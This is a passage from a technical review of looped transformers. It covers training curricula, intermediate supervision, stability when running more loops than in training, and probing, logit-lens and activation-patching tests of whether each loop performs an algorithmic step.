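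*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained transformers on tasks with several recurrence rules. Adding a second rule lowered accuracy on the first, but accuracy recovered with further training. Learning the rules one at a time succeeded where joint training failed, and it allowed two-layer models to learn five rules and four-layer models to learn ten.

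### Pairs before chains

For S₅, which no run learned under the ordinary length curriculum, Zhang and colleagues tried an operator-first curriculum, which begins with a long stage on pairs alone:

1. Train on lists of up to two operations for 20,000 steps.
2. Train on lists of up to 4, 8 and 16 operations for 10,000 steps each.
3. Train on lists of up to 32 operations for 12,000 steps.

All ten runs succeeded, and each got at least 92 percent of 64-operation lists entirely right.

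The time models take to learn pairs suggests why this helps. The table gives the number of training steps they need to reach 98 percent accuracy on two-operation lists.

| Group | Pairs of operations | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₄ | 576 | about 500 | not given |
| ℤ₆₀ | 3,600 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| A₅ | 3,600 | about 4,000 | not given |
| S₅ | 14,400 | not within 40,000 | 6,500 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model gets stuck when it has to learn the pairs and the chaining at the same time. A plausible reason is that longer lists give little useful feedback until the model can combine pairs reliably.

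The failure on S₅ is a problem of optimization. S₅ became learnable when only the training procedure changed, so the architecture could already represent a solution. Circuit complexity implies that a model of fixed depth probably cannot solve S₅ at every length, but this limit doesn't apply directly, because with T = n the effective depth grows with the list. A₅ has the same theoretical limit, yet models learned it in eight runs without a special pair stage.

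The A₅ models had width 128 and the successful S₅ models width 256, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. The operator-first curriculum also lasts 62,000 steps, while the ordinary one lasts at most 48,000, in four stages of up to 12,000 each. Group size alone doesn't determine the difficulty, because A₅ took longer than ℤ₆₀, which has the same number of pairs. The order of operations doesn't matter in ℤ₆₀, which may make its pairs easier to learn.

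A pair stage suits a run that fails at the second position, but the stalled A₅ runs could already combine pairs.

### Warm starts from another loop schedule

A trainer can reuse the weights from a successful run under a different loop schedule. Zhang and colleagues continued training from such weights for 6,000 steps on lists of up to 16 operations and 8,000 steps on lists of up to 32, and every attempt succeeded. The logarithmic schedule uses far fewer loops on long lists than T = n does.

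| Group | Change of schedule | Successful runs | Frontier speed before | Frontier speed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₅ | T = n to logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S₄ | T = n to logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| S₄ | Logarithmic to T = n | 4 of 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The speed changed to suit the new schedule, as the frontier speed rule predicts. A warm start seems to keep the parts of the procedure that are hard to learn and adjust only its speed. Models switched from the logarithmic schedule to T = n also solved lengths that no run from scratch had solved under either schedule.

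For A₅, this suggests first finding a seed that succeeds with T = n and then reducing the number of loops. Runs from scratch with the logarithmic schedule also split into successes and failures, and did worse overall. The table counts a model as successful if it chains operations and generalizes to longer lists, but such a model can still make many errors. On 32-operation lists, the retrained A₅ models got 61 percent of positions right with the scheduled eight loops and 76 percent with 12 to 16.

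### Revealing one token per loop

Forcing a model to read its input step by step seems a natural way to teach it a step-by-step procedure. Zhang and colleagues tried this by revealing one more token at each loop. The model runs for n + 2 loops, which leaves a little time after the last token appears.

This worked very well on parity, where the models generalized to four times the training length, but it failed on A₅ and S₅. Adding a loss at every loop on the tokens revealed so far did not help.

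The schedule controls when the model receives information but doesn't train it to combine operations. That probably matters little for parity, which has only four pairs to learn. The failure on S₅ is unsurprising, since these runs had no separate pair stage. A₅ is more informative because some models learn it when they receive the whole input from the start, although most runs fail even then.

Training can also stall when gradients don't pass through every loop. Zhou and colleagues adapted Bansal and colleagues' progressive loss, which sends gradients only through the loops after a random starting point. Two of the three models trained this way never exceeded 60 percent accuracy on 32-symbol inputs. When gradients passed through every loop, with the same random loop counts, all three models reached 100 percent. Progressive loss had helped Bansal and colleagues' convolutional networks, so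 its effect may depend on the architecture or the task.

### Repeating the final answer at earlier layers or loops

In theory, labels for intermediate states can strengthen the training signal when the signal from the final answer alone is too weak. A variant that needs no new labels trains earlier layers or loops to predict the final answer too.

Sesodia and colleagues added the ordinary loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 of their untied 32-layer model, with a total weight of 0.3. This rescued two of five runs at a learning rate of 0.001. Lowering the learning rate had rescued more, so it is the better remedy to try first.

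An early answer can be useful for a task that needs only one lookup. Massoli and colleagues trained looped models to recall facts about synthetic people, applying a loss at every loop and a separate normalization step before each loop's readout. In all eight configurations, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop. Models trained with a loss only at the last loop took between two and about seven loops to reach 95 percent of their final score. Both kinds ended up equally good, but the extra losses make it possible to stop sooner.

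*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) also reports a slight benefit from applying a loss at all 16 internal iterations instead of only the last. Accuracy on puzzles rose from 99.72 to 99.93 percent, and the average number of model calls per solved puzzle fell from 6.2 to 3.9.

The same method can interfere with a computation that needs several loops. In a small experiment in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), adding the same next-token target at every loop raised the cosine similarity between the first and last loops' states from 0.47 to 0.82 and reduced accuracy. On an eight-hop walk, this kind of loss would penalize the first loop for not having made all eight hops, which would encourage it to guess.

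### A different label for each loop

Labels that follow the procedure step by step avoid this problem, but they also fix how many steps the model should take per loop. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* compared five pairs of looped models on eight-hop walks. Within each pair, the models had the same starting weights, training inputs and number of updates. One model was trained only on the final answer after loop 8. The other was also trained on the correct node after each earlier loop, so its labels specified one hop per loop.

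After training, both models ran one more loop with their weights frozen. The model trained with step labels made another hop, while the one trained on final answers kept its answer. Because every training walk had the same length, the model with step labels had learned to make hops but not to stop.

The experimenters then trained a small linear layer to adjust the state before the extra loop, to find out which moves the frozen block could make:

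| Requested move | Trained with step labels | Trained on final answers |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | 100% | 66.5% |
| Two hops | 13.2% | 50.5% |

Step labels made the model more reliable at the single hop but less able to make two hops at once. A second experiment, with the looped language model Ouro, showed a larger loss in accuracy. The task was to remove neighbouring pairs of antonyms from a list of words, one pair per step. The experimenters trained two versions of the model on up to four deletions with four loops, then fitted a linear layer to each for up to eight deletions in the same four loops. On problems with five to eight deletions, the version trained on final answers reached 98.0 percent accuracy, and the one trained with step labels reached 7.8 percent.

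If longer problems will get more loops, the fixed pace can be an advantage. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, took their labels from written solutions, with one line of working per loop. For 3 × 2 + 6 ÷ 3, the target is "6 + 6 ÷ 3" after the first loop, "6 + 2" after the second and "8" after the third. Since the lines differ in length, padding fills the unused positions on the left, and the loss ignores all of it except the last padding token. The total loss is

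ℒ = ℒ_ans + λ ℒ_iter,

where ℒ_ans covers the final answer, ℒ_iter averages the loss on the lines of working over all the loops, and λ sets its weight.

Yu and colleagues trained one model on three tasks: arithmetic, the number of edits needed to turn one string into another, and the longest increasing subsequence of a list. With or without step labels, looped models were almost perfect at the training lengths. On longer problems, such as arithmetic with up to 25 operators after training on at most 15, the model trained with step labels did better. It also produced accurate intermediate steps for these problems, and Yu and colleagues then used those steps to train an ordinary language model.

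Supervising intermediate steps requires a correct intermediate result for every loop. Each result must fit into the space of the input, or the trainer has to split it into shorter steps. Someone also has to choose the procedure in advance.

Training can supervise intermediate states without specifying which loop should produce each one. Zhou and colleagues labelled one randomly chosen position in each input instead of always the last, and still applied the loss only after the final loop. Models trained either way answered every 32-symbol test input correctly after 32 loops. After 64 loops, the models trained on random positions still got 99.8 percent of final answers right, compared with 22.3 percent for those trained only on the last position. When the label falls on an early position, the model must keep that answer until the final loop, so it learns to retain answers as well as compute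 them.

### Hints from textbook algorithms

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks, usually graph networks that apply the same update repeatedly, to imitate textbook algorithms. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) provides hints, which are labels for the algorithm's state after each step. For insertion sort, which moves each new item left until it reaches its place, the hints include the current order of the items and the positions the algorithm is working on.

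Hints take effort to design. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) points out that each algorithm needs its own hints, and that the network must be able to compute each hint from the previous one in a single update. Hints that suit one architecture may not suit another.

The benefits are uneven. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022), hints mostly lowered accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the hint labels but kept the extra computation that a hint-trained network performs between steps. They trained on inputs of up to 16 items and tested on inputs of 64. Their network beat the standard hint-trained one on 14 of 18 tasks. The four sorting tasks all use the same hint-free model, and if they count as one task, the result is 11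 of 15.

Hint-ReLIC reversed the result by using hints better. It trains the network to ignore parts of the input that don't matter for the current step, and it beat the hint-free network on 11 of 14 tasks, again counting sorting once. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then added a loss that encourages similar internal states for lists whose elements are in the same relative order. This raised their sorting score from 90.7 to 98.7 without any hints, above Hint-ReLIC's best of 95.2.

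Supplying the correct hints as inputs during training, a form of teacher forcing, can also hurt performance. In *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (2022), it hurt performance on sorting and on Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a graph, but it helped on a simple string-matching algorithm. The proposed explanation for the harm is that the network learns to rely on correct hints, which it doesn't have at test time.

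A network may also learn little from its hints. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort and plotted its two losses separately. The loss on the final answer fell quickly while the loss on the hints hardly moved, a difference the combined loss would have hidden. After four steps, they could read a fully sorted list from the network's state for 32 of 64 test inputs, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on every one.

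They then built a network that follows insertion sort much more closely. It compares only neighbouring items, and after every step it converts each item's internal state to one of a few fixed roles, such as "the item being inserted". Trained on lists of 16 items, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 items correctly. But it needed additional labels for the state of the algorithm's inner loop, and without them it failed even on lists of 16.

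## Running the trained loop longer than in training

If a model has learned one exact step of a procedure, it should stay correct when it runs for more loops than in training. It can solve longer problems, and on short ones it should keep its answer after it finishes. A model that has learned the step only approximately repeats a small error in every loop, and the errors can build up until the answer is wrong. Running extra loops is an easy way to test what a model has learned, although a failure can have several causes.

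### A window of useful loop counts

For graph connectivity, Yang and colleagues worked out how large the repeated error is and when it makes the answer wrong. Their model loops a single layer of linear attention, and each loop triples the distance it can reach in the graph. The input is a matrix P that describes how a quantity placed on one node spreads to its neighbours. On a path, for example, each node passes a quarter of its share to each neighbour and keeps the rest. Multiplying P by itself many times spreads the quantity evenly over the node's component, which is all the nodes reachable from it, and never into another component.

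After t loops, the state is

h(t) = s(t) P^(3^t) + (1 − s(t)) E, with s(t) = γ^((3^t − 1)/2).

E is a matrix that ignores the graph and links all pairs of nodes equally. The graph signal s(t) is the share of the state that still depends on the graph, and γ is a single number computed from the weights. If γ is 1, the model computes exact powers of P. Yang and colleagues proved that training instead settles on

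γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^T_train − 1)).

Here δ is the expected squared error that exact powers of P would leave after T_train loops, because the quantity would not yet have spread evenly. The symbol κ is the expected number of components beyond the first.

γ ends up below 1 because of the loss after T_train loops, which equals ½[κ(1 − s)² + δs²], where s is the graph signal at that point. Lowering s shrinks the unfinished part of the computation, which reduces the second term, but it also blurs the boundaries between components, which raises the first. The loss is lowest at s = κ/(κ + δ). The γ that produces this s works well for T_train loops, but in a longer run its exponent roughly triples with each loop, so the graph signal soon collapses.

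Suppose δ/κ is 0.1 and T_train is 2, so γ ≈ 0.976. The model decides whether two nodes are connected by computing a score between 0 and 1 for the pair and comparing it with a threshold, which is 0.5 in the experiments. If the graph has two components of equal size, an unconnected pair scores at most (1 − s)/(1 + s), and it reaches that score once the quantity has spread evenly.

| Loops | Graph signal s | Highest score of an unconnected pair |
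|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The model can therefore run for up to four loops on such a graph without predicting false connections. It also needs a minimum number of loops to score connected pairs above 0.5, and this minimum is higher for long, thin graphs. If a graph needed at least five loops, no loop count would work for this model.

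The model that Yang and colleagues trained with three loops on four-node paths needed six loops to solve a graph of two 16-node paths. Three loops can span 27 edges, more than the 15 between the ends of such a path, but the values that reach the far end are still too small. In this set-up γ should be about 0.99998, and the theorem guarantees the right answer at every loop count from 6 to 10. By the same formula, the graph signal falls from 0.61 at ten loops to 0.22 at eleven, where the model would label every pair of nodes as connected.

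On random 128-node graphs, accuracy likewise rose with the first extra loops and then fell. The models also succeeded at some loop counts outside the guaranteed window.

### The choice of T_train

More training loops make δ smaller, which brings γ closer to 1 and widens the window. Suppose the training paths have s nodes and T_train is the number of loops the theorem requires for them. For large s, a single test loop count then works on all paths of up to nearly s² nodes. One more training loop raises this limit to nearly s⁴.

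But a model with more loops can be much harder to train. If γ starts at 0.96, the graph signal at the end of training runs is about 0.2 with four loops and less than a millionth with six, and the gradient shrinks with the signal. Yang and colleagues found that, at equal compute, models with up to four loops reached the best γ, while those with six or eight stayed near their initial loss even with separately tuned learning rates. In a second experiment with ten times the compute, six loops worked as well as four, but eight still failed.

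Starting γ at about 0.999 solved this problem for all three loop counts. However, a model initialized this way can solve harder graphs before any training, so training accounts for only part of the result. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing several loop counts at equal compute on problems harder than those in training.

The theorem assumes a model with linear attention and a step that rescales each row of the state to sum to one. It also assumes training on the population loss, with a data distribution that does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. The weights must start positive and in the same two-part form as in Ye and colleagues' analysis. Test graphs must have as many nodes as training graphs, and some training graphs must have several components. If every training graph were connected, κ would be zero and the model would learn to label every pair of nodes as connected.

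With this initialization, the model computes powers of P for any positive γ, so the algorithm is in place before training begins, as in the convergence proofs for regression and the power method. The theorem shows how precisely training tunes the algorithm, but not whether training could find it from random weights.

### Rescue and decline in trained models

Models with fewer built-in assumptions also improve and then decline as the number of loops increases. Zhang and colleagues ran their group-word models for different numbers of loops on lists of 32 operations, the longest length used in training. The table gives the average percentage of positions answered correctly.

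| Model | 8 loops | 16 loops | 24 loops | 32 loops | 48 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄, logarithmic schedule | 69 | 97 | 91 | 85 | 78 |
| A₅, switched from T = n to logarithmic | 61 | 76 | 52 | 26 | 13 |
| ℤ₆₀, logarithmic schedule | 75 | 74 | 45 | 12 | 5 |
| S₅, T = n | 26 | 51 | 78 | 99 | not given |

The S₄ and A₅ models improve beyond their scheduled eight loops because the computation frontier needs more loops to reach the last positions. This is good evidence that the models learned a repeatable step, since a rule fitted to exactly eight loops would not be expected to solve further positions in order. The later decline shows that these models don't preserve their answers as looping continues.

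Zhang and colleagues report that models trained with looser schedules stay stable. The S₅ results don't test this because they end when the frontier finishes. The group's parity models are better evidence, since their accuracy held steady from 16 to 48 loops.

The training schedule affected stability in other experiments too. On binary addition, Kuo and colleagues measured how often a predicted sum changed from one loop to the next. Models trained with one fixed loop count per length were often accurate only in a narrow range of loops, and their predictions could keep changing for many loops. Models trained with random loop counts were accurate over a wider range and their predictions settled sooner, though a prediction can settle on a wrong answer.

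Architecture also matters. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) compares two looped models with the same training schedule, TRM and InfiLoop, on difficult sudoku puzzles. TRM solved 62.2 percent of the puzzles at an effective depth of 468 layers but 58.1 percent at 1,872 layers. InfiLoop solved 90.9 percent at 1,872 layers. In the second half of the run, TRM made an average of 77 changes to its cell predictions per puzzle and ended with slightly more wrong cells than it had at the halfway point.

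Looped language models also vary in how their accuracy changes with more loops. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), a version of Ouro with 1.4 billion parameters correctly predicted 60.5 percent of the tokens in mathematical problems at its training depth, and 58.0 percent two loops later. Another model, Huginn, improved from 45.4 to 62.0 percent over its loops. Predicting text has no known sequence of correct steps, so these figures cannot show whether a procedure broke down.

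### Computing an answer and keeping it

Accuracy can fall after the training loop count even when the model's computation is sound. The machine simulators that Zhou and colleagues trained only on the last position lost most of their correct answers between loops 32 and 64. A single extra loop reduced accuracy from 100 to 60.8 percent.

To check the computation, Zhou and colleagues replaced the state at position 8 after loop 8 with the state from another input to the same machine. In all 237 test pairs for each of ten models, every later answer, read at the loop where it first appeared, matched what the machine would produce from the new state. The models had learned to execute the machine exactly, but had not learned to keep an answer in the loops after it first appeared.

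Varying the number of loops during training can help a model stay accurate when it runs for longer than in training. Models trained with exactly four more loops than the input length had 30.0 percent accuracy at loop 64. When the number of extra loops varied randomly from zero to eight, still averaging four, accuracy was 85.6 percent, although some of these runs did not fully learn the training lengths.

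A user can also save each answer outside the model as soon as it appears. Freezing the internal state at that moment does not work. When this was done in 12 models, they got all 32 answers right on at most 2 percent of inputs, because later positions depended on how the state would have changed over the next few loops. In two other groups of models, waiting two to four loops before freezing restored nearly all final answers.

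### Decaying states and compounding errors

The computation itself can break down on longer inputs. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan trained a looped model to follow chains of up to 11 relations (hops) between entities, with the loop count matched to the input length. The model answered 70.3 percent of 19-hop questions correctly, but only 1.6 percent of 29-hop questions.

This model keeps the current entity at the answer position. On the 29-hop questions, it computed hops 12 to 19 correctly only 5.5 percent of the time. Liang and colleagues then replaced the state at the answer position with the state from the same loop on a 19-hop version of the question. Accuracy on those hops rose to 83.6 percent, so the model could still perform the step when given a good state. Both runs had completed the same number of loops, so the longer input, not just the looping, had damaged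 the state. The internal signal that marks the next relation also weakened, to about a third of its earlier strength by hop 23.

Errors at single hops then compound. If h_k is the probability of a first error at hop k, given that all earlier hops were right, the probability of completing K hops without error is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K).

Liang and colleagues found no sustained recovery after a first error in the runs they examined, so final accuracy should roughly follow this product. If the model made no errors in the first 11 hops and had a constant error rate after that, its 70.3 percent accuracy at 19 hops would imply an error rate of about 4.3 percent per hop, and accuracy at 29 hops would still be 45 percent. Actual accuracy at 29 hops is 1.6 percent, so the error rate must rise, as the decaying states suggest.

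A model that repaired its errors would avoid this, but such models seem rare. When Zhang and colleagues overwrote the state at a position the frontier had already passed, an A₅ model restored the right answer within one loop. In the S₄ and S₅ models they tested, the damage was nearly total and permanent.

### Fixed points, re-injection and normalization

The safest way to run a loop indefinitely is to reach a fixed point, a state that the block maps to itself. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives three conditions for a useful fixed point: nearby states must move towards it, it must depend on the input, and these properties must hold over a broad range of weights so that training can find them.

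Re-injecting the input at each step helps keep the loop's final state dependent on it. Without re-injection, a loop such as h ← 0.5h + 1 converges to 2 from any starting value, so the result doesn't depend on the input. If the loop instead adds the input x each time, as in h ← 0.5h + x, it converges to 2x. Labovich proved that without re-injection, almost every setting of the weights has only isolated fixed points, so the input can at most determine which one the loop reaches. The effect of small changes in the input also fades exponentially as such a model converges to a stable fixed point, which leaves little training signal for improving which point each input leads to.

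The connectivity model of Yang and colleagues has this weakness. It takes in the graph only at the start, and when γ is below 1, its state eventually approaches the same stable fixed point, E, whatever the graph, which makes the fixed point useless.

Labovich's result does not rule out exact algorithms without re-injection when the inputs are discrete. Giannou and colleagues' hand-built computer has no re-injection, and its rounding step keeps every possible final memory separate. One of the trained designs in *Beyond the Training Horizon* also lacks re-injection, but answered 85.9 percent of 14-hop questions correctly after training on at most 11 hops. Re-injection also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its answer, since the models of Zhou and colleagues had it and still lost theirs.

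Normalizing the state after every loop can make a fixed point more stable by shrinking the differences between nearby states. Labovich tested this with single-layer looped transformers. The best models with this normalization beat the best without it by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. On prefix parity, with 32-bit training strings and 512-bit test strings, both reached the maximum score, while no model without re-injection solved any test string. The success on 512-bit strings suggests that global attention alone doesn't explain why Zhang and colleagues' transformers failed on 256-bit strings.

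Normalization inside the block may also help keep the loop stable. Buehlmaier (2026), in *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers*, argues that it makes the block less sensitive to small changes as the state grows, and reports that the loop eventually contracts near every verified fixed point. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that existing designs trade stability against effectiveness, and adds a loss penalty that pushes states towards stable fixed points.

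Labovich describes the three conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They concern behaviour near a fixed point, so they don't guarantee that the model gets close to it or that the answer there is right.

### Wrong rules and imprecise copies

The strongest evidence that a model has not learned the algorithm is an error that persists at every loop count, on an input that needs no more steps than the training inputs did. Suppose a looped connectivity model solves random graphs but fails, however long it runs, on pairs of chains with the same diameter as those graphs. A shortcut such as counting neighbours can explain this failure. An imprecise step cannot easily explain it, because the same number of steps works on the random graphs.

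In a different kind of failure, the model reaches the correct answer on time but later loses it, like the arrow-task models that made another hop after reaching the answer. This is evidence that the model hasn't learned when to stop, but it may still have learned the step.

Accuracy that declines gradually as problems get longer suggests that the model has learned an imprecise copy of the algorithm, especially if the step works again when the model receives a correct intermediate state. The connectivity theorem describes such a copy, with the distance of γ from 1 measuring its imprecision. The copy can still be useful if the user measures the range of lengths and loop counts in which it works.

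Sudden collapse just beyond the training length is harder to interpret. Two of Zhang and colleagues' parity models failed on every 64-bit string, but a string counts as a failure if even one bit is wrong. A model whose frontier breaks near the end therefore gets the same score as one whose frontier never passes position 32. Measuring accuracy at each position and loop would separate the two cases.

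Success on longer problems also does not prove that a model follows the intended steps. On some arithmetic tasks in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, models correctly answered problems longer than those in training, even though many of the intermediate values could be read only weakly, or not at all, from their states. When different intermediate values lead to the same final answer, a model can merge them and still be right.

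## How to test whether each loop performs a step

A correct final answer does not show whether each loop performs a step of the intended algorithm, because that depends on the states between the first loop and the last. A trainer can test this in four stages. The trainer first checks the model's answers on inputs where the algorithm and a shortcut give different results. In the second and third stages, the trainer looks for the algorithm's intermediate results in the states between loops, using trained probes and then the model's own output layer. Finally, the trainer changes the state and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

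### Inputs on which the rules disagree

The trainer writes the suspected shortcut down as an explicit rule, computes its answer next to the algorithm's, and keeps the inputs on which they differ. The arrow example had this list:

4→7, 0→3, 6→1, 2→5, 3→6, 7→2, 1→4, 5→0.

Following four arrows from node 3 gives 7, while counting three places down the list from node 3's arrow gives 0. A model that keeps giving the answers produced by counting has probably learned to count down the list. The test inputs should need no more steps than the training inputs did, so that an imprecise step cannot explain a failure.

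Passing this test rules out only the shortcuts that someone thought of. The test also cannot distinguish between exact methods that reach the same answer. For example, walking six hops forward from node 3 ends at the same node as walking two hops back. The walks differ only in their intermediate nodes, which are 6, 1, 4, 7 and 2 going forward and just 0 going back.

### Linear probes for every intermediate state

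A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's hidden state. On the arrow task, the trainer fits one probe for each pair of hop and loop, with the node reached after that hop as the label. If the model makes one hop per loop, the node reached after hop 3 should become readable after loop 3.

Sesodia and colleagues probed the state after every layer at the position just before the answer. They fitted the probes on 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 1,000. The five queries in a prompt share a cycle, so splitting by query would have put some of the same cycles in both sets.

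A probe can learn the task by itself, so high accuracy is not enough to show that a loop performs a step. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They also tested probes on random labels, one assigned to each word in the vocabulary. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2. The linear probe did better on the gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, with 26.0 points against 4.5.

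Sesodia and colleagues fitted their control probes to shuffled labels and counted a node as readable when selectivity reached 0.5. The control probes never got more than 19 percent right, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. This preserves any tendency for some labels to be more common at some positions, so the control measures how much a probe gains from that tendency alone.

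A second control is to probe an untrained looped model, which shows how much is readable before training. In the arrow task, probe accuracy on the untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so a control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

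The trainer should also predict when each state should become readable. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* for ordinary transformers that track the order of objects through a list of rearrangements. A step-by-step method makes the state at one more position readable with each layer, so three positions are readable after three layers. Repeated doubling makes eight positions readable after three layers, and a constant-depth method makes every position readable after the same few layers. The same reasoning applies to looped models, with loops in place of layers.

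A probe's failure to find the intermediate states is strongest as evidence against the algorithm when every step is one-to-one, as on a cycle, because the model then cannot merge states and still answer correctly. A successful probe shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that later loops use it.

### The logit lens

To use the logit lens, the trainer stops the loop early, applies the model's own final normalization and output layer to the intermediate state, and records the answer. The lens needs no training, so it cannot learn the task by itself. In the arrow example, the lens should give the answers 6, 1, 4 and 7 after loops 1 to 4 if each loop performs one hop, and 1, 7, 7 and 7 if each loop performs two.

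The trainer should check the code by confirming that the lens, applied after the last loop, reproduces the model's answers exactly. The trainer should also look at individual walks before averaging them, because *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* found walks that advanced at different speeds within one model.

A negative result is weak evidence that a loop doesn't perform a step, because training fits the output layer only to the final state, and earlier states may hold the node in another form. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of reading Huginn, whose loop has four layers, on short arithmetic problems. The plain lens applies the output layer directly to a state, while the other method passes the state through the model's coda first. After the fourth layer, the plain lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", but the coda gave digits.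 After the first layer, the plain lens gave mostly digits and the coda gave words such as "clarification". A trainer should therefore test each layer separately, with each available decoder. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step computation, but say that their tools could have missed it.

A positive result doesn't show that the model can use what the lens reads. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, the lens still read the right entity from 96.9 percent of states that had gone through extra loops. But the model could hardly use the entity in that form, and a score for the next hop computed from those states fell from 0.650 to 0.038.

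### Activation patching with a predicted answer

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the technique as overwriting some of a network's activations with ones saved from a run on another input, then observing the output. The donor is the run that supplies the saved activations, and the receiver is the run whose activations are overwritten. The test is most informative if the trainer predicts the receiver's output beforehand.

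The receiver starts at node 3 with four hops, so its normal answer is 7. The donor has the same arrows and hop count but starts at node 2, so its walk is 2→5→0→3→6. If the model makes one hop per loop, the receiver is at node 1 and the donor is at node 0 after loop 2. At that point, the trainer copies the donor's state at the answer position into the receiver and runs the last two loops. The model should continue 0→3→6 and answer 6.

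Two outcomes would count against the hypothesis:

- **The answer is still 7.** The later loops do not depend on the copied state. They may use information stored at other positions.
- **The answer is some other node.** The model cannot continue from the copied state, or the patch covered only part of it. Some nodes in Sesodia and colleagues' task have two-digit names, and patching one position usually changed only the first digit, so they patched two.

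An answer of 6 still does not prove that the model takes steps. The donor's own answer is also 6, so a model that finds the answer in the first loop and then carries it along would pass. A donor with different arrows separates these cases. Let its walk be 3→7→4→1→6, again with four hops. After loop 2, the predictions are:

| What the donor's state holds | What the receiver does next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
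| Node 4, two hops left | Follows its own arrows, 4→7→2 | 2 |
| Node 6, no hops left | Keeps the answer | 6 |
| Nothing the later loops use | Finishes its own walk | 7 |

The first row corresponds to one hop per loop, and the second to either two hops per loop or an answer found at once. Sesodia and colleagues ran both kinds of test, and their models mostly passed the first and failed the second. A failure on the second test is hard to interpret, because the state might store an arrow's place in the list instead of the node's name. Listing the arrows in the same order of starting nodes in both prompts would rule out that explanation.

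A narrower patch can test the lookup itself. In loop 3, the donor looks up the arrow that leaves node 4. That arrow points to node 1 in the donor's list but to node 7 in the receiver's. If the arrow is at the same position in both lists, copying only the donor's attention weights should make the receiver fetch node 7, while copying the attention's output should give it node 1. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* used patches of this kind, with attention weights from the wrong loop or an unrelated graph as controls.

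### Why settled loops look alike

Two common tests need less compute. One skips a loop and checks whether the answer changes, and the other measures how similar successive loops are. Zhang and colleagues proved that both can mislead once the state stops changing. Let G be the effect of one loop on a given input, and suppose the state reaches a fixed point h*, so that G(h*) = h*.

1. Every later state is also h*, so skipping any of the later loops leaves the final state and the answer unchanged.
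2. Any measure computed from G and the current state, such as an attention pattern, is then the same at every later loop, whatever the earlier states were.

In the arrow example with four loops, a model that makes two hops per loop finishes after loop 2. A model that counts down the list might finish after loop 1. In both cases, skipping loop 4 does no harm, and loops 3 and 4 look identical.

The result also holds approximately. If each late loop moves the state by at most ε and G does not magnify differences, skipping k of those loops changes the final state by at most kε. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) proved a similar bound for attention, which shows that attention patterns must become alike from loop to loop as the state settles. Similar patterns in late loops are therefore weak evidence that the model repeats a step.

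Similarity scores can make a state look settled when it is still changing. Blayney and colleagues found this in untrained models without re-injection, whose states kept growing. If the state has length 100 and a loop adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.99995, however important the added vector is.

Zhang and colleagues showed that we can learn very little from these measures in practice. They trained 64 looped models on prefix parity and adding one, varying re-injection, position codes, loop schedule and seed. All 64 were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Even among models that differed only in seed, it ranged from 10 to 95 percent.

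Skipping one loop never changed a correct answer in the 50 models that solved enough test inputs. Every similarity measure had a rank correlation with length generalization between −0.32 and 0.32. (A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the models in the same order, and −1 means they put them in opposite orders.) The states of all 64 models changed by less than 1 percent per loop in the last third of the run, so the fixed-point argument probably explains the failure.

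Skipping loops is more informative when tried at every point in the forward pass. Zhang and colleagues skipped one, two or four loops in a row from every possible starting loop. Models with a computation frontier gave all the same answers only when the skipped loops came after the frontier had finished.

### Convergence time

*Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* points out that when more loops no longer help, the loop may have no effect or the computation may be finished. Its measurements support the second explanation, since the outputs change a great deal in early loops and then settle. To find out what kind of computation has finished, Zhang and colleagues measured how the time it takes depends on input length.

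They define the convergence time τ(n, i) as the first loop from which the answer at position i of an n-symbol input no longer changes:

τ(n, i) = min{k : ŷᵢ(t) = ŷᵢ(T) for all t from k to T}.

Here ŷᵢ(t) is the answer read from the state after loop t. For each length, the trainer takes the slowest position, using only inputs that the model solves. The growth with length then indicates the kind of procedure:

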